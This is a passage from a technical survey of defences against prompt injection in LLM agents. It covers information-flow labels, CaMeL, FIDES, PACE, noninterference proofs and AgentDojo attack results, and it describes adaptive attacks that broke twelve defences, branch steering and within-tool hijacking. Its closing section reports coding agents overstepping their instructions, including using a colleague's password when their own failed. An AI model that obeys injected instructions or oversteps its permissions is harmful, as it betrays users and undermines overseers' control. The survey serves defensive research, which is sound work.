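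The mathematics dates from 1976, when Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described a system by its security classes, a relation → and an operation ⊕. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes b from a₁ to aₙ, and each letter stands for that value's class, the step is secure only if

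a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b

Denning argued that the classes must form a lattice, an ordering where any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class that information from both may flow into. Her reasons are mostly about consistency. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, because a program could move it in two steps. The sum a + b must rank at least as high as a, because a program could set b to zero and read off a. The lattice also lets software check a long task one step at a time, because any sequence of secure steps is secure.

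Integrity and confidentiality need separate labels. The user's medical record is trusted and secret, while an advertisement is untrusted and public, so neither is simply "higher" than the other. Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes that using a single label for both imposes conflicting constraints, so no information can flow between classes.

### Biba's rule

Kenneth Biba worked out the theory of integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had until then concentrated on secrecy, but Biba wanted to stop the wrong people from corrupting data and programs. He compared a direct threat to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in someone's food. A system can block an indirect threat only if it tracks where data came from and how it arrived. Prompt injection is an indirect threat because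 the attacker only supplies something for the agent to read.

One of Biba's policies lets a program read low-integrity data but then lowers the program to that data's level, so it can't modify anything above that level. Narisetty and colleagues apply this policy to agents by barring a model that has read untrusted data from authorising a high-integrity action. Biba also described a stricter policy that forbids reading low-integrity data, but a mail assistant under that policy couldn't open most mail.

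In practice, the whole context window has one label that combines the labels of everything in it, and every output of the model inherits that label. One stray advertisement therefore makes all later outputs untrusted, even if it had no effect on them. But nobody can reliably trace which words influenced an output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method that tries to identify the messages that influenced the output and reruns the model on only those.

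### The schedule, line by line

The three-line program for John's schedule reads today's calendar into `entries`, has a model turn them into `summary`, and emails `summary` to John. Suppose that only the user may read the calendar, and that a stranger wrote one of today's entries.

| Line | Value or decision | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `entries` | Untrusted, because a stranger wrote one of them | The user |
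| 2 | `summary` | Untrusted, because it comes from `entries` | The user |
| 3 | The decision to send an email | Trusted, because the planning model made it before any model read the calendar | Not relevant here |
| 3 | John's address | Trusted, because it comes from the user's contacts | Not relevant here |

Costa and colleagues define two policies that apply to the third line. The trusted-action policy allows a call with real consequences only if no untrusted content influenced the decision to make it. Designers can extend this requirement to chosen inputs, such as the recipient. The permitted-flow policy allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is already permitted to read the data.

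The email to John satisfies the trusted-action policy but not the permitted-flow policy, because John isn't among the calendar's readers. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a tool send data if it satisfies either policy. They reason that a decision made without untrusted influence reflects what the user wanted, and this user did ask to show John the schedule.

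An ordinary agent would fail the check here. It reads the calendar into its own context window, so its call to email John is untrusted and John still isn't a permitted reader. A call to email the stranger would fail for the same reasons. The labels don't distinguish the legitimate email from the attack, so the orchestrator has to block both or ask the user. Systems that use labels therefore usually keep the quarantine as well, so that the planning model's context window stays trusted and legitimate actions can pass the check.

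In the program that looks for Bob's address, `address` inherits an untrusted label from the email. A policy that requires a trusted recipient therefore blocks the message or prompts the user to confirm the address.

The stranger can still make the summary include a claim that the budget meeting is cancelled, because the policy allows the email's body to be untrusted. Requiring a trusted body would prevent this, but would also block every schedule that includes a stranger's invitation. A compromise is to give each calendar entry its own label, so that code can copy the user's own entries into the email and list the stranger's separately.

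### The monitor that checks the labels

Labels protect nothing until software checks them. Security engineers call such software a reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 study by James Anderson. The MITRE report gives three requirements:

- It checks every access.
- Nobody can alter it without authority.
- Someone can prove that it enforces the policy correctly.

Each of these can fail in an agent. A developer may put checks on the email tool but also give the agent a command line that can send mail without those checks. The agent may be able to edit the file that holds the policy. The proof is possible for a small program but not for a language model.

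### CaMeL tracks values through a program

CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind, puts the monitor inside the custom interpreter that runs the planning model's program. As Willison explains, the planning model writes in a restricted version of Python because models already write Python well. The interpreter records which variables each new variable was computed from, and before each tool call it checks the inputs against a policy for that tool. For example, reading the latest email is always allowed, but sending an email requires a trusted recipient, and the system can ask the user about an unknown address.

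CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are really labels that record each value's source and permitted readers. They differ from the capabilities Dennis and Van Horn proposed, which are unforgeable tokens.

The planning model never sees what the tools return, so a user could run it on a company's servers and run a smaller quarantined model at home. The company would receive the request about Bob but not the email.

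*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python has features that make it hard to guarantee where information flows, such as errors that interrupt the normal order of steps. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end.

### FIDES labels an ordinary agent loop

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planning model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete program beforehand. The software labels the context window, each variable and each tool result. It hides a result in a variable only if showing that result to the model would make the context window's label more restrictive. The model might therefore see an email's date while the body stays hidden.

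This lets FIDES handle some tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and to add any meeting to the calendar:

1. FIDES fetches the emails and hides their text in variables.
2. A quarantined model answers "yes" or "no" to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planning model reads this answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
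5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable.

Strictly, the answer in step 3 is untrusted and should block step 5. The exception for yes-or-no answers can allow step 5, but Costa and colleagues didn't include it in the version they tested. The planning model can also open a variable and read all of it. The model's context window then becomes untrusted, and the model can't take consequential actions for the rest of the task unless a policy such as permitted flow allows them. Kolluri and colleagues contrast this with CaMeL, where the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

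In one test on AgentDojo with label checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which hides data in variables. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, so the main benefit of the variables is that they let more legitimate tasks pass.

### PACE checks each call at the last moment

CaMeL and FIDES rely on labels following data through every step. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often lose the labels because data passes through tools and models that don't carry them. PACE leaves the agent unchanged and examines each tool call just before it takes effect.

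It first freezes the call, so that nothing can change between the check and the action. It then compares each input with values it has already seen and adds the call to a graph of where data came from. If an address matches one in an earlier web page, the graph connects the two. Next come two checks:

- The path check looks for a route in the graph from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect, and finds the cheapest way to cut it. That usually means blocking the call.
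- The effect check compares what the call would do with what the user authorised.

For the effect check, software turns the user's request into a capability, in close to the original sense of the word. A capability for the schedule task might allow one email to John, during this task only. PACE creates capabilities from the authenticated request alone, so nothing the model writes can create or widen one.

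The late check also deals with tools from untrusted suppliers. Li and colleagues describe an add-on whose code always sends an email and whose written instructions tell the model what to put in it. A harmless version and one that asks for a password can have identical code, so someone reviewing only the code would approve both. The difference appears only when the agent is about to send the email.

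PACE can lose track of a value's source if the model rewrites the value in its own words, because the new text may match nothing in the record. Li and colleagues distinguish a certified version, which their proofs cover, from the more permissive version they tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. Restoring calls lets the agent complete more tasks. In one comparison on AgentDojo, an agent with only the path check completed 13.6% of tasks, one with both checks completed 65.2%, and an undefended agent completed 76.8%. But the separation between untrusted data and harmful effects may not hold for a restored call.

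| | CaMeL | FIDES | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model chooses actions | All at once, in a program | One at a time | One at a time |
| What the software tracks | How each variable was derived | Labels on the context window and on each value | A graph of matching values |
| Whether the planning model may read untrusted content | No | Yes, but it then loses most of its authority | Yes |
| What decides whether a call goes ahead | The source and permitted readers of its inputs | The labels of the decision and its inputs | The user's authorisation and the recorded paths |

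### Noninterference

Labels can provide a formal guarantee called noninterference. For integrity, this means that no change a stranger makes to untrusted text can affect anything labeled trusted. For confidentiality, it means that changing a secret never changes what the public can see.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of it for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A computer has checked the proofs. Programs in LLMbda can prompt a model, start a separate conversation, clear a conversation and run code that the model writes. The theorem covers every program in the language, whereas earlier proofs covered particular designs.

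To state it, imagine an observer who sees only values whose labels rank at or below some level n. Two starting states x and y are indistinguishable, written x ~ₙ y, if they differ only in values this observer can't see. For a program P that involves no chance and always finishes, noninterference means

x ~ₙ y ⟹ P(x) ~ₙ P(y)

In the schedule example, let n be "trusted", and let x and y be two calendars that differ only in the text of the stranger's entry. John's address and the decision to send an email must then be the same in both runs. The summary may differ, because its label is "untrusted".

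Language models do involve chance, so the theorem compares the probabilities of outputs. It also allows hidden values to affect whether a program finishes, since a monitor that stops a forbidden action ends the run. The full statement is

x ~ₙ y ⟹ P(x)ₙ ⌣ P(y)ₙ

Here P(x)ₙ is the set of probabilities for what the observer sees, which add up to less than 1 if the program sometimes fails to finish. Two sets of probabilities are compatible, written ⌣, if there is a third set that adds up to no more than 1 and in which each output's probability is at least as large as in both of the others.

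Suppose an agent's public output is "yes" or "no". With one secret, it gives each answer half the time. With another, it answers "yes" 50% of the time and "no" 30%, and fails to finish in the other 20%. These are compatible because a single 50–50 split gives each answer at least as much probability as either secret does. If the second secret instead produced "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, a single split would need at least 70% for "yes" and 50% for "no", which exceeds 100%. The theorem rules this out because an observer could learn about the secret from the answers themselves.

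The theorem shows that even a plan from a completely compromised model can't get past the checks, unless the program contains deliberate exceptions. But the developer must label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The proof also treats all data sources as part of the program, while a real agent uses outside services that change on their own.

None of the three systems above has a guarantee this broad. Garby and colleagues found no comparable theorem for CaMeL, and Li and colleagues state that PACE's certificates do not establish noninterference. For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers direct copying of secrets but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would in effect stop an agent from doing anything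 publicly visible once it had read a secret.

Noninterference also doesn't guarantee that a trusted decision is correct. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious bank transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which a stranger could have written. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This was the result the task required, and no untrusted text had influenced it, but the model would presumably have done the same if the payment had been for a new car.

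### Endorsement and declassification

Many useful tasks need an exception to the rules. Endorsement changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted, and declassification lets more people see private data.

Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming mail and replies with the category as the subject line. The category comes from an untrusted email, so the email tool would reject it. The program therefore checks that the category is on a fixed list and then endorses it.

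Endorsing free text is riskier. Kolluri and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an email. In Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, but the user then vouches for everything in the email, including any instruction they overlooked.

Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on a banking agent written in LLMbda, and only two succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file because the task required it. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate payment fail. Labels can't resolve this, because the user wanted the file's contents to determine where the money went.

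Garby and colleagues prove that the guarantee for confidential data holds no matter how a program endorses untrusted data. Their agent also chooses which data to endorse when it writes its plan, before it reads anything untrusted.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether to share private data depends heavily on the situation. A user who is happy to send John today's meetings may not want him to see next week's, so approving one email is safer than changing the label on the whole calendar.

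### Labels that start out wrong

All of this depends on the first label each piece of data receives. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, that text is labeled trusted, and every later check relies on the wrong label even if the check itself works correctly. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed version of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone added the missing labels.

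Some sources don't fit either label. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a company's searchable document store "partially trusted", because most designers rely on it but some attackers have planted text in such stores. With only two integrity labels, a developer must either risk an attack or give the company's own manual the same label as an email from a stranger.

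This problem may not show up in tests. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but it gave FIDES perfect information about where attacks would come from. The zero successful attacks show that the checks work when the labels are right. A company that installs such a system must label its data without a list of future attacks.

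### What a branch gives away

Information can also leak through which actions a program takes. Suppose an assistant sends John a standard apology on days when the user's private calendar shows a hospital appointment. The email contains nothing from the calendar, but John may work out what it means. On other days, he also learns something from not getting an email.

Denning called this an implicit flow. She credited J. S. Fenton with the usual defence, which is to give the program's current position its own label. While the program is inside a branch that depends on a secret, everything it does counts as secret. Sending the apology to John would then require permission, even though its text is harmless.

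This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a monitor that watches a single run can't label a change that didn't happen. One remedy is to analyse every branch before the program starts. Dorothy and Peter Denning's 1977 paper *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes how a compiler can do this. LLMbda, whose programs may include code that a model has just written, instead stops a run before it can change less secret information from inside a secret branch. Stopping can itself reveal something, so the theorem makes an allowance for runs that don't finish.

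Small leaks add up if an attacker can cause many runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking missed some implicit flows, and that its automatic retries ran outside the monitor, so a leak could repeat. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated similar leaks.

For most assistants, wrong labels and careless endorsements seem more urgent than leaks through branches. Either mistake can let a complete instruction through on the first attempt, while a branch leak usually reveals a little at a time, and only to someone who can watch what the agent does. Branch leaks matter more when the secret is short and valuable, such as a password reset code. In that case, a designer can keep the code away from any step that affects visible actions and limit how often the agent may retry.

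## How confined agents fare against attackers

Most confined designs come with an argument that attacks should fail, and a few come with a proof. Tests are still useful, because a developer can mislabel a source, write a rule too broadly or leave a tool unchecked, and a proof usually assumes the developer made no such mistakes. The results so far favour confined agents, but much of the evidence comes from attacks that predate the defences.

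### The AgentDojo benchmark

The usual test, AgentDojo, measures both whether an agent does its job and whether an attacker can hijack it. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and files; a Slack chat workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as getting money sent to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases. Later versions have more, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number above 900.

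In each case, the benchmark places the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, and runs the agent. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether any money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

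Testing against a fixed set of attacks can reveal that a defence is broken and lets researchers compare defences on identical tasks, but it can't show that a defence will resist an attacker who knows how it works. Debenedetti and colleagues considered it extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks. Many researchers have nevertheless kept using one of the original attacks.

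That attack works poorly against recent models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran it against two models from 2026 on 20 banking cases each, and it never succeeded against either model without a defence. When the test added Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, the attack succeeded in two of the 20 cases on one model, which is too few to support a conclusion. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports no successful attacks in any set-up on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL. A test that uses a recent model and only the original cases could therefore give a perfect score to a defence that does nothing.

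### Progent's own results

Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules, did well on AgentDojo when the attack still worked against undefended agents. Shi and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, and attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Software approved every request to widen the rules, as a careless user might, which made the test harder. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also found no successful attacks against Progent with hand-written rules, or against the competing system it introduces.

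On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without already knowing which tools to trust.

They also tried three attacks on the model that updates Progent's rules, including an automated search. These raised the success rate only slightly, and Narisetty and colleagues report rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. This is encouraging, but designers' tests of their own defences have often proved unreliable.

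### Twelve defences that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The researchers' automated attacks ran in a loop, in which software proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers allowed the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how little computing power that would take. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

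| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, which adds markers, reminders or warnings to the context window | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% against all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering, in which a separate model looks for malicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
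| Secret checks, which rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case against Data Sentinel; 76% against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2% under fixed attacks, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all on the same benchmarks. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

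On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore still fail against human attackers.

All twelve defences depend on a model to recognise an attack or ignore it, and none confines an agent as CaMeL, FIDES or Progent does. MELON comes closest to confinement because it compares the tool calls from two runs of the agent, but it still relies on the model behaving differently in the second run. Five of the fourteen authors had also helped design CaMeL, which they didn't include.

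The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's judgement, but only indirect evidence about confinement. An attacker can beat a filter with text that the filter misclassifies, but beating Progent requires doing harm through calls that the rules allow, or fooling the model that writes the rules. That seems harder, but the designers of the twelve defences were also confident, so this impression could be wrong.

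### The LaunchSafe replication

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent security products built on this kind of defence and so had an interest in the result. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model much weaker than GPT-4o, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules.

They took the first eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's bank, Slack workspace and office environments and paired them with every attacker goal in the same environment, which makes 160 cases. They ran the undefended agent and Progent against AgentDojo's standard attack, then ran Progent against an attack aimed at the model that writes its rules. The table gives averages over three runs, with utility measured under attack.

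| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attack success, mean** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| Utility, bank | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Utility, Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Utility, office | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
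| **Utility, mean** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

Progent cut attack success about sixfold, and the results varied little between runs. The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack.

The office cases contribute nothing to the comparison, because the model ignored the injections there even without a defence. In a typical case, the user asked for a summary of some appointments, and the model gave it and did nothing else. The result therefore comes from the other 112 cases.

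Some of Progent's apparent security on Slack may come from its lower utility, because an agent that fails at more of what it attempts will also fail at more of the attacker's tasks. The banking tasks give clearer evidence, since utility there stayed at 31.9% while attack success fell from 19.0% to 1.9%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model writes the rules and reconsiders them after each tool call.

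An attack success rate of zero means much less if the agent barely did anything, and this problem affects other tests too. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped.

LaunchSafe's test covered one defence, one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. It left out the travel tasks, where the model got stuck in long loops. It also didn't include an automated search for better attacks, or an attack that used only calls the rules already allowed. Narisetty and colleagues call the result a preliminary data point, which seems about right.

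### Broader adaptive tests

A larger test supports the same conclusion. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a model write new attacks against ten defences, four of which restrict what the agent may do. The attacking model had six rounds to improve each attack. It learned only how many times each attempt had succeeded, and it knew neither the defence nor the user's request. The tests covered five models and 389 AgentDojo cases. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five when undefended:

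| Defence | What it relies on | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | A model that filters out suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | A planned list of steps, and a model that judges departures from it | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Code that blocks sensitive inputs taken from untrusted content | 6.4% | 4.4% |
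| CaMeL | A fixed program and labelled values | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive figure is sometimes lower because Ma and colleagues didn't let the search reuse an existing attack. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer estimate.

PIGuard had a perfect score against the original attacks but not against the adaptive one. The adaptive attack succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL and at most 7.7% against Progent on any of the five models. Against DRIFT, it succeeded more than twice as often as the original attacks on every model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's use of a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, which makes part of it a filter. CaMeL's low attack success rates should be discounted somewhat because, with GPT-4o-mini, it completed only 26.3% of tasks without an attack,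 compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent.

Open-ended requests also made some agents easier to attack. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole task and 54.2% where the user had asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list". Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly avoided this increase. On open-ended requests, Progent's rules and DRIFT's plans often limited the agent to reading, while ROPE blocked sensitive inputs that didn't come from the user. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Progent let through five of the 24 attacks (20.8%) on such requests.

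Ma and some of the same colleagues also designed ROPE, so its results need an outside check. Their attacker was much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used. It practised against versions of Progent and DRIFT that had a different supporting model from the one in the final test, so Ma and colleagues describe its success rates against those two systems as a lower bound.

Other tests from the second half of 2026 were smaller or had more mixed results. A reduced adaptive search that Li and colleagues ran against PACE succeeded on none of 30 targets. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

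*SafeFlow* (2026) presents a system that tracks how information moves between cooperating agents. Three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 20.9% to 24.5% of the time. SafeFlow uses a model to help reconstruct where data came from, and under these attacks it recovered only 72.5% to 85.9% of the dangerous paths. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES don't have this weakness, because code attaches them as the data moves.

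The most discouraging result comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent's rules and a simplified version of CaMeL to agents that type commands to a computer's operating system. Neither measurably improved security in tests of 200 cases for each of five models, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A likely explanation is that a rule such as "this task may only email John" needs a tool made for sending email, whereas a command line can do almost anything in many different ways.

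*AutoPI* (2026) points out that even an adaptive search may overstate a defence's strength if it leaves out a whole technique. None of these tests attacked a confined agent with the heavy computing power, full knowledge of the defence and hundreds of human attackers that broke the twelve earlier defences. Until one does, the low figures for CaMeL and Progent are good evidence of protection against ordinary attackers but weaker evidence of protection against determined ones.

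### False summaries

Some harms require no forbidden action, so even perfect checks would not prevent them. The most common is false text. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and an injection in one hotel's listing makes the model always choose that hotel. The user gets bad advice even though the agent calls only the tools it should.

Shi and colleagues excluded two attacker goals of this kind from their tests of Progent. They argued that an attacker who controls a listing could simply put lies in it, which would fool a human reader too. This argument is only partly convincing, because a hijacked model can also misreport hotels whose listings the attacker doesn't control, just as one email can distort a summary of a whole inbox.

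Published attack success rates mostly leave out the harm done when an injection makes an agent's answer wrong. AgentDojo marks the task as failed in that case, but the failure only lowers the agent's utility under attack, a score that doesn't separate it from an ordinary mistake. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to address attacks that change only text. They expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

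### Misuse of permitted actions

An attacker can also do harm with actions that the task requires. In 17% of AgentDojo's security cases, the tools the agent needs for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, so removing unnecessary tools can't help. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep a permitted tool but change a sensitive input, such as the account that receives a payment.

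Code can check those inputs, but a strict check also blocks legitimate requests. In the small banking test in *aiAuthZ*, a list of approved payees stopped every payment to the attacker. It also stopped a legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%.

Attackers can also exploit plans with several branches, such as the program that forwards any email a model marks "urgent". *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls this branch steering and classes it as a data-flow integrity failure, because untrusted data determines which approved branch runs.

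The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that these agents' plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given run, and an attacker can try to trigger any of them. In the paper's design, the agent checks what it sees in more than one way before taking a branch. A designer can also leave out any branch that would do serious harm if an attacker chose it, or require a person's approval before the agent takes it.

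## Whether confinement contains a model that errs or oversteps by itself

AgentDojo's attack scores measure only harm that an attacker intends. They leave out mistakes the planning model makes without an attack, such as picking the wrong John or canceling a meeting that nobody mentioned. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses the term "harmful misoperation" for cases like these, where an agent turns a vague or half-understood request into an irreversible action that the user never wanted.

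### The trusted planning model

Quarantine, fixed plans and labels keep hostile text away from the planning model, or limit what that text can do. They assume that the planning model will choose well if nobody interferes with it. Costa and colleagues list the language models among the trusted parts of FIDES, though they note that models misread users' intentions and make needless tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. Dongol's proofs also assume a trusted planner. Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026) combines a fixed plan with labels, and explicitly doesn't defend against alignment failures, in which the model itself departs from what people want.

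This assumption suits the study of prompt injection, but it means that the proof doesn't cover the model's own mistakes. Suppose the user's contacts include two Johns, no stranger has written anything in the calendar, and the planning model makes one of two mistakes while sending the schedule.

| Design | It picks the wrong John | It also cancels an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The email goes out | The appointment goes, because the orchestrator makes any call the planning model requests |
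| Fixed plan | The email goes out | The appointment goes only if the plan included the cancellation from the start |
| Labels | The email goes out, because the address comes from the user's own contacts | The appointment goes, if nothing untrusted influenced the decision |
| Action selector | Code can stop when it finds two matches | Nothing happens, unless the developer prepared such an action |
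| Progent's rules for each call | The rules block the email only if they name the right John | The rules block the call |
| Read-only access to the calendar | The email goes out | The calendar service refuses |

The action selector can detect when the model has chosen the wrong John because its developer assigned the lookup to code. Progent's rules are less reliable for this because a model writes them from the same request and may choose the same wrong John.

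Fixed plans protect against a model's own errors more than their assumptions imply, because a model that has finished planning can't improvise when something goes wrong. In SPA, the planning model runs once per request. If any check or step fails, the software ends the task without running the model again to revise the plan. Girrens and Wang chose this so that hostile text couldn't shape a second plan, but it would also stop an agent from looking for a way round a rejected password. Several of the incidents of 2026 began with such an obstacle.

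### Limits outside the model

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption, that the agent's own model is untrusted and may even be working for an attacker. In their system, TACIT, the model acts by writing programs in a restricted version of Scala. A program can reach a file or the network only through a capability, in the original sense of an unforgeable token. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses and rejects code that uses one it isn't allowed to use.

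In one example, an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The contracts arrive in a sealed wrapper. The agent's program can apply a function to the contents only if that function holds no capabilities, and the result stays sealed. A hostile model therefore can't read the text or send it anywhere, but it could still compare the wrong contracts or write a useless summary to the approved file.

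*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the problem of the wrong John more directly. It describes a program outside the model that checks each sensitive input, such as a recipient, against the user's request. If the request leaves the recipient unclear, the program accepts only an address the user wrote out. The design covers wrong values that come from trusted material, even when there is no attack. It still depends on a component that works out what the user meant, and its guarantee excludes that component's errors. The component should be easier to test than the planning model because its job is narrower.

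The broadest limit of this kind is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a program. The operating system, or software that imitates a separate computer, controls which files the program can open and which network addresses it can contact. The model's reasoning can't change these limits. If the sandbox has no internet connection, an agent that concludes it should contact a real company will get an error message when it tries.

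Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think every agent should be sandboxed as far as possible, so they don't count sandboxing among their six designs. They also suggest replacing ordinary commands inside the sandbox with weaker ones. For example, a standard command for finding files can also run code on them, so an agent should get a tool that only searches.

### How often agents overstep

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents overstep on harmless requests, with no attacker. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios, each of which an agent could complete without exceeding its instructions, and ran four agents on them about 7,500 times in total. Three of the agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to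 27.7% of runs, depending on which agent software ran it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* gives good evidence that the software around a model matters, but its rates of overstepping are probably higher than those in everyday work, because Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that would tempt a careless agent and tested the agents with their permission checks off. *SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.51% of tasks, which is probably also high because its scenarios were designed to draw out this behaviour.

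Newer models did better in a more realistic test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each partway through, and had another model play the user for the rest. They ran three situations on three recent models, for a total of 900 trials. The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 for overstepping on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten trials got the lowest score.

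In one of the three situations, the agent's own password failed while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's password in 1 to 6 of 100 cases. If the situation came up a thousand times at a large company, that rate would mean 10 to 60 changes made under someone else's name. The company could prevent all of them by keeping the colleague's password out of the agent's sandbox.

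Written instructions help, though not with every model. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when the same request left this out. When Lim and Neo tried a written ban on bypassing a file's write protection, two of the models stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it sometimes.

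### Claude models in real systems

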